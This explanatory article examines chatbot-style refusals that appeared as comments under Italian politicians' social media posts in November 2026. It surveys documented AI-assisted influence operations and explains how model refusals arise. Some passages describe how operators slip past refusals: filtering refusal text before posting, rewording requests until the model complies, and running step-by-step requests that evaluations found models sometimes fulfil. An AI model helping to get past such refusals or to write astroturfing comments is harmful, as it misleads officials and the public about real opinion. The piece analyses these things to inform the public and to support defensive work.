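# AI refusals posted as comments under Italian politicians' posts in November 2026

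## What appeared under the politicians' posts

In mid-November 2026, comments that read like a chatbot refusing a request appeared on Facebook and Instagram under posts by Italian politicians of several parties. In some, the writer said they could not produce a message insulting a political party, and in others that they could not try to persuade particular members of the European Parliament (MEPs) to back a proposal. Most of the Italian press interpreted the comments as a network of fake accounts malfunctioning in public. That is a reasonable guess, but other explanations were circulating within a day, and nobody had confirmed any of them.

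The guess assumes that the comments came from a *bot network*. A *bot* is a social media account on which software makes the posts, and a bot network is a group of bots under one *operator*, the person or organisation that runs them or orders their comments. An operator who needs many comments that do not look copied can have a *language model* write them. A language model is an AI system, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text in answer to a written instruction, called a *prompt*. The companies that sell access to these models provide an *API*, an interface through which the operator's software can send prompts and receive the answers automatically. Sometimes the model answers with a *refusal*, stating that it will not do what the prompt asks and often offering something milder. If the software posts every answer it receives, the refusal appears as a comment.

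The news channel Sky TG24 gave roughly this account on 14 November in *Bot contro politici italiani sui social* (2026), presenting it as a hypothesis. Other outlets used the phrase "revolt of the bots", which la Repubblica had put in its headline. The phrase is a poor description even if the hypothesis is right, because in that case the software was working as it always had and only the text passing through it had changed.

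### The first comments and the first reports

La Repubblica seems to have published the story first, early in the afternoon of Saturday 14 November. Its opening lines, republished by the Italian aggregator Zazoom in *Rivolta dei bot contro i politici italiani* (2026), describe members of the national parliament, MEPs and ministers finding messages from suspicious accounts under their profiles. The news agency Adnkronos followed at 15:41 with a piece by Alessandro Pulcini, and Il Fatto Quotidiano published *Non posso scrivere un messaggio per insultare uno specifico partito politico* (2026) nine minutes later. Sky TG24 published at 17:06. By the end of the evening, the story had reached most large Italian newsrooms, the Lega had demanded to know who was running the accounts, and Carlo Fidanza, one of the MEPs concerned, had released a video giving his own explanation. The story spread abroad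 on Sunday, when the Slovak agency TASR ran a short report.

Reports differ on when the comments began. Postilla, a site that compares different outlets' versions of a story, dates them from 14 November in *Commenti identici da chatbot sotto i post di Salvini, Fidanza e Nardella* (2026). On the afternoon of 14 November, Il Fatto Quotidiano reported that they had been appearing over "the last two days", according to the extract in Zazoom's *Non posso scrivere un messaggio per insultare uno specifico partito politico* (2026). That would put the start at about 12 or 13 November. On 15 November, Domenico Giordano wrote in il Giornale's *La guerra dei bot ai politici* (2026) that the comments had been arriving "for some days".

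These dates may conflict less than they seem to. Giordano was writing about a group of MEPs who work on farm policy, while Postilla's date goes with a story about Salvini, Fidanza and Dario Nardella, of whom Salvini is by far the best known. The comments could well have been accumulating under the MEPs' posts for several days before journalists noticed, and become news only once they appeared on the page of Salvini, a deputy prime minister. Checking this would require the date of the first comment.

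It is also unclear when the comments began. Il Giornale's *“Si devono vergognare”. La verità di Carlo Fidanza sulla “rivolta” dei bot* (2026) quotes at length from Fidanza's video, in which he said that campaigns of this kind were nothing new to him and that MEPs are often targeted on social media and through thousands of emails. If he is right, comments from the same source may have appeared under these posts long before the refusals began in mid-November, without attracting notice, since a comment that argues for an amendment looks like any other comment.

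### Whose posts, and how many comments

Nearly all the coverage names Salvini, Fidanza and Nardella. Il Fatto Quotidiano also names Camilla Laureti. Giordano's list in il Giornale has six MEPs, all members of the European Parliament's Agriculture Committee. It leaves out Salvini, who is not an MEP. In total, the reports name seven politicians.

| Politician | Party | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Matteo Salvini | Lega (right) | Party leader and deputy prime minister |
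| Carlo Fidanza | Fratelli d'Italia (right) | MEP, head of his party's group in the European Parliament |
| Dario Nardella | Partito Democratico (centre-left) | MEP |
| Stefano Bonaccini | Partito Democratico | MEP |
| Camilla Laureti | Partito Democratico | MEP |
| Salvatore De Meo | Forza Italia (centre-right) | MEP |
| Raffaele Stancanelli | Elected in 2024 on the Lega's list | MEP |

The list is probably incomplete, since la Repubblica wrote of ministers and members of the national parliament in the plural. Still, six of the seven politicians on it sit on the same committee, and they come from parties that agree on very little. That suggests an attempt to influence a vote on farming more than an attack on the right or the left.

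Salvini is the exception. He had posted on Instagram in memory of Valeria Solesin, an Italian who died in the attack on the Bataclan concert hall in Paris on 13 November 2015. Corriere della Sera reported a long series of identical comments under the post, in an article excerpted in Zazoom's *Commenti identici sotto i post di Salvini Fidanza e Nardella* (2026). No campaigner, on farming or any other issue, would have chosen that post by hand. Automated commenting would fit with what Giordano noticed on the MEPs' pages, where the same message began to appear automatically whenever one of them posted. Software that comments on the newest post would comment on a memorial as readily as on a speech. This does not explain why Salvini's account was targeted.

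The comments appeared on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta. Giordano names the two platforms together when discussing the MEPs, and the Solesin post was on Instagram.

Nobody published a count of the comments or of the accounts behind them. Il Fatto Quotidiano wrote of "numerous" suspicious profiles and Sky TG24 of "several". The only figure comes from a teaser by RaiNews, the public broadcaster's news channel, which appears among the related items in Zazoom's *Non posso insultare un partito* (2026). It mentions "hundreds" of identical messages, with no method behind the number. Sky TG24's article also contains the phrase "hundreds of fake social accounts", but the channel was describing how systems of this type generally work, not measuring this one. The size of the episode is therefore uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, since a few dozen accounts commenting repeatedly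 or several hundred commenting once could have produced what the reporters described.

### Two kinds of refusal

The comment that made the headlines was a refusal to write an insult. Corriere della Sera quotes it, in translation, as "I cannot write a message intended to insult a specific political party." A second sentence offers help with "a neutral account of the proposal" instead.

The other kind concerns persuasion. Sky TG24 and Open, an online newspaper, both quote a comment whose writer could not produce a message aimed at "persuading specific MEPs to support a legislative proposal". Giordano gives a fuller example, whose writer could help with a neutral and factual comment on "the CMO proposal", but not with one meant to persuade specific MEPs "to sign a pledge or support amendments". The proposal would change the common market organisation (CMO), the EU's set of rules for agricultural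 markets. The Agriculture Committee has to settle its position on the plan, which matters a good deal to farmers, livestock breeders, cooperatives, food companies and consumer groups.

A model that refuses a request usually restates it, so the refusal gives a rough picture of the prompt. If the comments are real model output, which il Giornale doubted, the prompt behind Giordano's example must have mentioned particular MEPs, amendments, and a pledge for them to sign. All of these are common in lobbying campaigns. An organisation draws up a pledge in advance and then asks politicians by name to sign it.

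Nothing in the persuasion comments suggests an attack. An operator who wants an MEP's signature on a pledge has good reason to stay civil, or at least to stop short of abuse. Fidanza read the comments the same way, saying that somebody had ordered the bots to try to make him vote a certain way in the European Parliament, and that the same had happened to Partito Democratico colleagues on the committee. This conflicts with the most widely repeated summary, that the refusals replaced attacks. Pulcini (2026), in *Bot e intelligenza artificiale sui social di Salvini, Fidanza e Nardella*, wrote that refusals appeared "in place of the insults". When the story reached Slovakia, Teraz.sk's *Pod príspevkami talianskych politikov sa objavili podozrivé komentáre* (2026) attributed to the Italian media the view that a network of fake accounts had posted refusals instead of planned political attacks.

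Even the insult comments look less like the remains of an attack when read with their second sentence, which many headlines left out and which offers to summarise the "proposal" neutrally. A prompt that simply asked for abuse of the Lega would have given the model no proposal to summarise. The offer makes sense only if the prompt was already about some proposal, and perhaps also asked for harsh words about a party that opposed it. The simplest reading is that this was the CMO proposal and that both kinds of comment came from one campaign, but the insult comments do not name the proposal, and two operators using similar tools could have left the same traces.

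The coverage does not make clear which comment appeared under whose post. Corriere della Sera's headline says identical comments appeared under posts by Salvini, Fidanza and Nardella. Giordano found the CMO wording, "with slight variations", under posts by the six MEPs. Sky TG24 quotes both kinds of comment without saying whose posts they appeared under. If all three are accurate, Fidanza and Nardella received both kinds. The reports that cover only Salvini's post mention only the comment about insults.

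The original language was almost certainly English. Corriere della Sera and Postilla both say so outright, and the Italian quotations bear them out, because they differ from one another in just the way that separate translations of one sentence differ. Corriere della Sera has a message *volto a insultare uno specifico partito politico*. The agency LaPresse, in the extract that Zazoom's *Messaggi bot sotto il post di Salvini* (2026) carries, has one *mirato a insultare un partito politico specifico*. The meaning is the same and the words are not. The neutral "account" of the proposal in Corriere della Sera likewise becomes a neutral "summary" in Adnkronos. (Some of the variation could go back to the comments themselves, since Giordano saw small differences between them.)

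An abbreviation in Giordano's specimen suggests that the persuasion comments were originally in English. He quotes the specimen in Italian but leaves the abbreviation as CMO. The Italian abbreviation is OCM, which Giordano uses a few lines later when he explains the proposal. A comment originally written in Italian would most likely have used OCM. Models generally answer in the language of the prompt, so English comments suggest English prompts. That is little evidence of the prompt writers' nationality, since English is also the everyday working language of campaigns in Brussels.

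### How the outlets explained it

Postilla compared sixteen outlets on 15 November and sorted them by political leaning: five on the left, four in the centre and seven on the right. Some readers would dispute its placement of Corriere della Sera on the right. It found that the outlets agreed that the comments were identical, in English, and used the stock phrasing of a chatbot declining to insult a party. The outlets disagreed about who had written them.

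On the left, la Repubblica and Open connected the comments with outages at Microsoft and OpenAI in the preceding days. Il Fatto Quotidiano stressed that politicians of both camps had received them. Fanpage, an online newspaper, differed most from the common account by reporting that many of the accounts belonged to real users, according to the headline in Zazoom's *Il problema dei bot sotto il profilo di Matteo Salvini* (2026). The centre outlets ANSA, La Stampa and Today mostly explained the mechanism and reported the Lega's demand for names. On the right, Il Messaggero and Corriere della Sera put the Lega's complaint about "armies of bots" in their headlines, il Secolo d'Italia used the phrase "never mind Russian hackers", and il Giornale gave Fidanza space to comment. HuffPost Italia, which Postilla counts on the left, also led with the Lega.

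The left-right pattern is real, but the outage theory also appeared outside the left-wing press. Il Messaggero mentioned the Microsoft failure in a headline, il Giornale opened its article on Fidanza with it, and QN, also on the right in Postilla's scheme, asked in its headline whether Microsoft was involved, as Zazoom's *Commenti ‘uguali’ sotto i post di Salvini e altri politici* (2026) records. QN posed the link as a question, while la Repubblica stated it as fact ("because of Microsoft and AI failures"), a difference that is arguably more telling than the papers' politics. Both were writing on the same afternoon and evening, and neither extract offers evidence of a link beyond the timing.

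Political leaning shows more clearly in which victim the coverage emphasizes. The headlines that led with the Lega suggested a failed attack on Salvini's party, while Giordano's column described a dispute over agricultural markets that did not involve Salvini. Both accounts draw on real comments, but the Lega version, which is the one foreign readers received, covers only one or two of the seven known targets, while Giordano's covers six.

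Il Giornale printed several incompatible explanations within sixteen hours. On Saturday evening it judged Fidanza's account the most credible, but added that it was equally plausible that somebody had set up the accounts to post exactly those messages and fake a revolt. At noon on Sunday Giordano thought a pressure campaign mixing fake and genuine profiles was very likely, but allowed that users might be reposting the refusals to protest the limits AI companies place on political questions. Postilla wrote that day that the explanations still differed and none had been confirmed.

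## How fake accounts get their comments from a language model

Since 2024, AI companies and outside researchers have published reports on networks of fake accounts whose comments came from language models. An AI company can read the prompts its customers send but can't see what happens once the text is in use, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges. Outside researchers have only the published comments and must infer the prompts from them. Together, the reports cover every step from a politician's post to a fake comment, but no single case shows all the steps, and in Italy only the comments were visible.

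### From a politician's post to a comment

A person first chooses targets, usually by listing accounts or topics. Software then checks those accounts and collects the text of each new post, so nobody has to look at the posts. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025), a security company's report on about 400 fake accounts on X, found that they often replied five to fifteen minutes after the original post, and sometimes within a minute.

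Some operators add a step to decide how each fake account should respond to a post. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes one who used Claude, the company's model, to choose whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore it. The comments under Salvini's memorial post suggest that the Italian operator, if there was one, did not have this step.

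Next, the software assembles a prompt. It combines the politician's post with the operator's message, limits on length and content, and often a persona, which is a description of the invented speaker. The best public evidence of what these prompts contain comes from replies in which the model mistakenly included notes about its instructions. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024), a Clemson University study of a network of fake accounts on X, describes such replies. According to one note, the reply did not repeat anything from the original tweet. Others mentioned a right-wing perspective, a character limit, and an instruction to leave out Israel. A person presumably wrote those instructions once, as a template, and software added each new post, so the operator may never read a complete prompt.

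Some operators start from a topic rather than from somebody else's post. Anthropic found an operator in Kenya who gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags and had it turn them into batches of exactly 50 tweets. Operators can check such text more easily before posting it, but it cannot respond to what a particular politician has just said.

The model then returns its answer, and a refusal comes back in the same form as a usable comment. Some operators have a person check the output at this point. In a campaign that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, staff corrected the material and a committee approved it. The accounts in Alethea's study showed signs that nobody had checked their posts. They used hashtags such as #Trump2021 and misspelled the name of Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, while praising her.

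Those accounts together published about 390 posts a day. At ten seconds each, one person could have read them all in a little over an hour, so volume alone does not explain the lack of checking. An operator who skips this step is saving a fairly small amount of work, or is confident that the model will not return anything embarrassing.

Finally, an account publishes the text, which software can also do. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. The Kenyan operator seems to have relied more on people, since some batches had a button for copying all the posts at once. Someone pasting comments by hand would have a fair chance of noticing a refusal, but might paste it anyway if bored or badly paid.

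After posting a comment, fake accounts sometimes stage a conversation around it. OpenAI found that in an operation it called Sneer Review, one account typically posted a comment and several others replied, apparently to suggest real interest. The accounts in the Clemson network only replied to other people's posts, and did not respond when somebody answered them.

### Why operators use a model

Before language models, the easy way to fill a comment section was to have many accounts paste the same text, but platforms can catch this just by searching for exact matches. A model can express one opinion in hundreds of slightly different ways. Alethea calls the result "PromptPasta", after "copypasta", the internet term for text that people copy and paste. In its study, replies about Leavitt kept using the words "honest" and "transparent" in sentences that were otherwise different. Alethea's detection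 software had more trouble connecting these accounts than if their posts had been identical. Sky TG24 says the supposed Italian network varied its wording to get past Meta's spam filters.

Linvill and Warren judged that the network they studied was probably cheap to run compared with the "troll farms" of the 2016 and 2020 US elections, which paid people to write posts. A language model also removes most of the cost of working in other languages. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French advertising agency that published articles in about 20 languages.

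The operator gives up some control in exchange. In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Some accounts in the PromptPasta network then defended the decision, while others, which had been praising the Trump administration, attacked it. Alethea thinks the model's output reflected the mood of online discussion instead of a script. That is plausible, but the comments would have looked much the same from outside if the operator had changed the instructions for some of the accounts.

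The Italian comments were nearly identical, even though a language model should help an operator avoid such repetition. The model may have refused many separate requests, since refusals of similar requests tend to use similar stock phrases. A network whose comments usually varied enough to go unnoticed would then become conspicuous once the model began to refuse. Alternatively, the operator may have requested a single comment and given it to many accounts. The small variations that Giordano saw under the MEPs' posts fit separate requests better, while the identical comments that Corriere della Sera reported under Salvini's post would fit a shared text. Screenshots of all the comments, with times and account names, would help greatly in deciding between these explanations.

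### What investigators have found elsewhere

The Clemson study is two years old and the models it describes are out of date, but it is still the closest published parallel to what Italians saw. Linvill and Warren found at least 686 accounts, which had posted more than 130,000 replies on X since January 2024. The accounts supported Donald Trump and other Republicans, and took sides in five Senate races and one House race. They also replied to posts about football, hockey and baseball, probably to look like ordinary users.

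The network began with an OpenAI model, and in May 2024 one of its accounts replied to Senator Sherrod Brown by introducing itself as an AI language model. In June the operator switched to Dolphin, a model whose developer had tuned it to refuse less, but one account still posted a reply that began "I'm sorry, but I can't write a tweet for you". So there is at least one well-documented case of a political bot network publishing its model's refusals. The Clemson researchers found these scattered among a huge number of normal posts, whereas in Italy the refusals are almost all that anyone has reported.

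Linvill and Warren worked only from public material and could not identify the operator. They thought the network was too large and too skilled to be the work of a lone enthusiast. Its choice of targets, which included candidates and issues, did not suggest a state operator either, and they considered a domestic campaign possible, if not likely.

In a 2025 case, Anthropic found the same kind of business by analysing use of its own model, Claude. It combined tools that summarise large numbers of conversations with classifiers, which are programs that flag potentially harmful requests and answers. The operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook as a paid service for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment. Claude helped to keep the personas consistent, wrote replies in the appropriate languages, and produced prompts for image generators.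 Anthropic banned the operator. The political messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but the company could not confirm a link to any state.

A service of this kind would fit the Italian comments quite well. An organisation with an interest in EU farm rules could hire a network instead of building one, and the contractor might know little about Italian politics, which would help to explain the English comments under Italian posts. This is a guess, and an inexperienced campaigner with a simple script could have produced the same result.

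The most recent of the three main cases relied much less on comments. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian campaign, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre presented itself as a platform on the Indian diaspora there, and that its local researchers apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which gave OpenAI a description of the campaign in the operators' own words. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had not caused.

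The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to produce material for publication, which is closer to what is suspected in the Italian case. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that they invented seven authors and placed almost 100 articles, mainly about the war between the US and Iran, with small outlets around the world. They also posted comments in bulk. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but could not identify the firm.

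Comments play a larger part in two cases from Anthropic's report of September 2026. LKM Company, the French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake news sites, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on and promoted their articles. In September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, which exposed them. In the other case, an Istanbul technology company sold access to a platform with about 1,000 fake accounts on X, aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. Claude refused some of the company's requests, and the operator responded by negotiating milder wording. This requires an operator who reads the answers, rather than a script that posts whatever it receives.

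In one case in the same report, an operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 fake accounts and compiled files on 18 MEPs and prominent journalists. The campaign concerned the Muslim Brotherhood and the war in Sudan, and nothing connects it with Italy or farm policy, but it does show that people who run such networks consider MEPs worth targeting.

### How many people such comments reach

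Most of these comments reached very few people. A typical reply from the Clemson network got several dozen views. By mid-September 2024, the network's replies had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or roughly one reaction for every 23 posts. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) reported Linvill's view that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters.

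Anthropic says that the 2025 service "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts, which makes it look more successful, but that phrase could include every real user whose post a bot liked or answered, whether or not the user took any notice. None of the content went viral. The operator seems not to have wanted it to, and concentrated on promoting moderate views over a long period.

A case on Facebook is closer to the Italian one. OpenAI found an operator who wrote in prompts that the aim was to flood comment sections there. The comments OpenAI located had at most single-digit replies, likes or shares, and most had none.

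Investigators often rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One to Category Six. Category One is for content that stays within one community on one platform. OpenAI put the Facebook campaign in Category Two, meaning it was active on several platforms with little sign that real people spread its content. Anthropic gave the LKM and Malaysian networks the same rating and put the Kenyan one in Category One.

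The Russian campaign in Latin America did far better. OpenAI placed it in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the Second World War whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish report followed, and a far-right Polish MEP then proposed an entry ban for Bandera's admirers. Comments had little to do with the campaign's success. According to NPR, OpenAI found that campaigns that got false stories into established media generally reached more people than those that depended on fake accounts.

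Comments under an MEP's post may do harm even if few people like or share them. Likes and shares are useful measures for a campaign aimed at the public, but a comment asking an MEP to sign a pledge needs to reach only the MEP, or perhaps an assistant who reports that the office is hearing a lot about some amendment. If the assistant takes the comments for the views of constituents, a few dozen could be enough. None of these investigations measured that kind of influence, which would be difficult because politicians rarely say what changed their minds.

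### Which parts of the process are visible in Italy

OpenAI's *Corrupt Comment* (2024) described an operation that closely resembled the supposed Italian one two years earlier. A small group of users used the company's API to generate English comments criticising members of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Fake accounts then posted the comments on X. People do therefore use language models in the way most Italian newspapers suggested, but the evidence that it happened in this case is much weaker.

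| Step | What people saw in Italy | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a post | Similar comments appeared whenever one of six MEPs posted | Software was monitoring the MEPs' accounts |
| Writing the prompt | Refusals that mentioned MEPs, a pledge, amendments or an insult to a party | The prompt had asked for these things |
| Getting an answer | Text in the usual phrasing of a chatbot | A language model wrote it, and the operator's software received it through an API |
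| Publishing | Several accounts posted the same or similar text | Software posted it and nobody read it first |

The safest of these inferences is that a language model wrote the comments, though it still depends on the wording alone. In il Giornale, Giordano inferred from the phrasing that an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude had written them, and Sky TG24 gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of suppliers. Neither had evidence pointing to a particular company. A refusal to write insults would do little to identify one. In a 2026 case, OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, and other companies' models also refuse such requests.

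It is less certain that the comments came through an API. A person can paste a request into an ordinary chatbot and copy the answer into a comment box, and the comment would look the same. The speed and regularity with which comments followed each new post suggest software, but the only evidence for this is Giordano's description, which gives no times. Alethea collected the replies it studied and found that they came within five to fifteen minutes. Nobody published comparable figures for the Italian comments.

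The evidence about the accounts is the weakest part of the case. Clemson's researchers looked at when each account first posted, how many followers it had and what else it posted, and Alethea found that most of the 400 accounts it studied were created in same-day batches. The Italian reports called the profiles suspicious but gave little such detail. Fanpage reported that many of them belonged to real users, a point Postilla singled out in its comparison. That report contradicts the idea of a purely fake network.

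## Why a model refuses and how the refusal becomes a comment

A model usually refuses because of rules written by its provider, the company that built it. The provider trains the model to follow those rules and may also run separate filters that check what customers send and what the model returns. This process affects how much the wording of the Italian comments can show about the operator.

### From a written rule to a refusal

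OpenAI's usage policies set out what customers may do with its models, and its *Model Spec* describes how the models should answer. When OpenAI introduced the *Model Spec* in 2024, it planned to use it as a guide for the researchers and trainers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people rate a model's answers, and training then makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If the guidelines lead raters to prefer a polite refusal over a manipulative political message, the model will tend to refuse requests for such messages. OpenAI also wanted to find out how far its models could learn from the document directly.

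Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a similar process called "character training", in which the company rewards answers that reflect certain values and traits, such as treating different political views with equal depth and rigour. Every conversation on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, also starts with standing instructions, called a system prompt, that repeat this point about political views. Customers who use the API generally write their own system prompts, so a bot network would be using a model with this training but without the Claude.ai instructions.

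A model's refusals come from tendencies it learned in training, not from a rule it looks up when a prompt arrives. Most systems also choose each word with a little randomness, so the same borderline request can produce a comment one time and a refusal the next. This may partly explain why the Clemson researchers found refusals scattered among normal posts from one network.

Anthropic runs automated classifiers that filter for signs of misuse. Its *Usage Policy* warns customers that real-time safeguards may block some answers, and that a block does not by itself mean the customer broke a rule. A classifier only has to sort text into acceptable and suspicious, so it doesn't need to write sentences. The refusals in Italy restated the request and offered an alternative, so a model probably wrote them as its answer. A filter would more likely have produced a standard notice or nothing.

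### What the rules say about political persuasion

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, along with spam and deceit. The current version took effect on 20 November, about a week after the comments appeared, but OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* already described the ban in the same terms in June 2026.

The article defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a political party or a ballot measure. People may use ChatGPT to brainstorm slogans or draft a speech they will give themselves, but not to automate campaign outreach or write messages for particular individuals or segments of the public, even if a human reviews each message first. OpenAI also bans fake comments as a form of astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous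 public support. The restrictions apply to every user, whether or not they work for a campaign.

OpenAI's line therefore depends mainly on scale and on who delivers the message. The *Model Spec* is closer to the wording of the Italian refusals because it addresses targeting. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI's *Model Spec*, 2025), the company said it would not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The February 2025 version contained a rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It was a platform rule, which ranks above instructions from developers and users, so at least in theory an operator who bought API access could not have switched it off by adding a line to the prompt.

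Of the two kinds of Italian comment, OpenAI's definition of campaigning covers mass messages insulting a party but not comments about EU farm markets, because a legislative proposal is not a candidate, party or ballot measure. Those comments might count as lobbying, which OpenAI bans but does not define in the article. Read literally, that ban would stop a farmer from asking ChatGPT for help with a letter to an MEP. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, because it says it supports responsible civic uses, but the rule leaves much to the model's judgment.

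In a statement about the 2024 elections, Anthropic said it prohibited the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying. It narrowed the ban in 2025, after users complained that it also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From then on, it prohibited uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that involved targeting voters.

The latest version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Its section on democratic processes no longer mentions targeting and instead bans automated messages sent to voters or public officials at scale "that conceal their artificial origin". Elsewhere the policy forbids customers to hide who is sponsoring a message meant to influence officials, or to use fake accounts to mislead people about how widely others share a view. A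 bot network that wrote to MEPs in the way most newspapers supposed would break the rules on automated messages and fake accounts, and very likely the one on sponsorship. These rules would allow one person to use Claude to write a single comment under their own name urging an MEP to back an amendment.

The date is close to the first refusals, but a new policy alone does not change a model's answers. The company would also have to retrain the model, replace it or adjust the filters.

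### Reading the CMO refusal

The CMO refusal that Giordano printed in il Giornale offered a neutral comment instead of a persuasive one. If a model really wrote it, the prompt can be inferred from the refusal, but not known for certain.

The prompt probably asked for a comment in so many words. A model that declines a request tends to offer a milder version of the same thing, so a request for an email would have led to the offer of a neutral email. The prompt also probably contained the abbreviation "CMO", since models usually pick up the terms they receive. Something like this would account for the whole sentence: "Write a short comment asking the Italian members of the Agriculture Committee to sign our pledge and support our amendments to the CMO proposal." (This is an invented example. Nobody has published the real prompt.)

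The refusal refers to MEPs in the plural, which suggests that the operator's template named several MEPs or described them as a group, and that the software sent much the same prompt every time. If the software had inserted the name of whichever politician had just posted, the model would more likely have declined to persuade "a specific MEP". A repeated prompt would help to explain why the comments were so alike. The plural is weak evidence, though, because models often generalise when they restate a request.

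The word "persuade" may be the model's own. An operator who wrote "ask" or "urge" could have received the same answer, so the refusal doesn't show that the prompt called for anything manipulative. The refusal also contains no mention of a persona, a fake account or a large number of comments. If the prompt had spelled these out, the model would have had a better reason to decline, and the refusal might well have included it. The prompt may have looked like an ordinary campaigner's request.

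The refusal also doesn't indicate which side the operator was on. A pledge can commit MEPs to stricter or looser rules, and amendments can move a proposal in either direction, so an animal welfare group or a meat producers' association could have received the same refusal.

The model's offer to write a neutral comment is fairly typical of how models decline political requests. The operator may not have wanted one, and the model would not necessarily have been right to supply it. Several hundred fake accounts posting balanced summaries of the CMO proposal would still have misled the MEPs about how many people cared.

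### Why the wording does not identify the model

A refusal to persuade specific MEPs might sound a little more like an OpenAI model than like Claude. OpenAI bans lobbying and has told its models to avoid targeted political manipulation, while Anthropic has dropped its general ban on lobbying.

Models don't follow their makers' rules closely enough for this to work. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% for adherence to its maker's rules, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower marks on avoiding political manipulation. These models are old by now, but the problem is general. An OpenAI model can write a message that OpenAI forbids, and Claude can decline one that Anthropic allows.

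Refusals also sound similar across companies. Even Dolphin, the less restricted model in the Clemson case, began its refusal with a familiar apology. Developers sometimes train new models on text that older models produced, and the new models can pick up the older ones' phrasing. OpenAI's latest policy forbids customers to use its models' output to train competing models, which suggests that some people do this.

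The Italian translations also hide small differences in the English phrasing that might help identify the model. Someone with the originals could send similar prompts to a range of models and compare the answers. This might rule some models out, but the tester would have to guess the prompt, and providers change their models often. The operator may not know which model wrote the refusals either. Some customers buy access through intermediaries that offer several companies' models and may choose the model for them.

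A person who had seen a few refusals could also write a convincing one by hand. The wording alone cannot exclude that.

### How software publishes a refusal

When a program sends a prompt through an API, it normally gets back a status code along with the text. The code shows whether the request went through. An outage or an invalid API password produces an error code. A refusal written by the model usually arrives with the code for success, because the model received the prompt and returned an answer.

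A simple commenting script checks for errors, takes the text out of the model's reply and posts it. Its author may have planned for failed requests, for example by having the script wait a minute and try again, but not for a successful reply that contains a refusal. This omission has no visible effect until the model starts refusing, and by then the operator may have stopped paying attention.

An API can also report a refusal in a separate field that software can read, particularly when a filter has stopped the answer. This helps only if the provider sets the field for that kind of refusal and the operator's script checks it. A refusal in ordinary prose may come without this signal, and the script can then detect it only from the text.

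Operators can check answers for refusals before posting them, but not perfectly. The crudest method is to search each answer for stock phrases and discard the matches. The comment about insulting a party opens with "I cannot", which even a very short list of phrases would have caught, so the operator probably had no such check. The CMO refusal is harder to catch because it opens with what the writer *can* do and refuses only in the second half. A script that searched the start of the answer for an apology or "I cannot" would have missed it.

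If an operator got these texts through an API, the refusals also suggest that the account was still working in mid-November and that the provider may not have noticed anything unusual. Anthropic says it may warn customers who seem to have broken its rules, slow or limit their access, or suspend it. A suspended customer would normally receive an error instead of an answer, and the comments would have stopped.

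### How often models refuse

Anthropic published test results for its models in April 2026. In the simplest test, it sent them 600 prompts about elections, written to resemble the way people talk to Claude. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. The score was the share of prompts a model handled appropriately, by declining the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would have scored 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%, or about one mistake in 600.

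The models did less well in a test closer to how an influence operation works. Anthropic simulated conversations in which somebody works towards a deceptive campaign step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time. The lower scores make sense because each step can look harmless on its own. A failure rate of 6% or 10% is also fairly useful to an operator, who can easily try again.

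Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run such a campaign without further prompting from a person. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, only Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks. Refusal was therefore the main obstacle for those two models, although Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction.

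These figures are weak evidence of how often a model would refuse the Italian prompts. The first test was about elections, and the CMO proposal was not put to a public vote. The harmful prompts asked for things like misinformation, whereas a request for a civil comment supporting an amendment is much closer to the legitimate half of the test. Anthropic also graded its own models, and both companies have since released newer ones.

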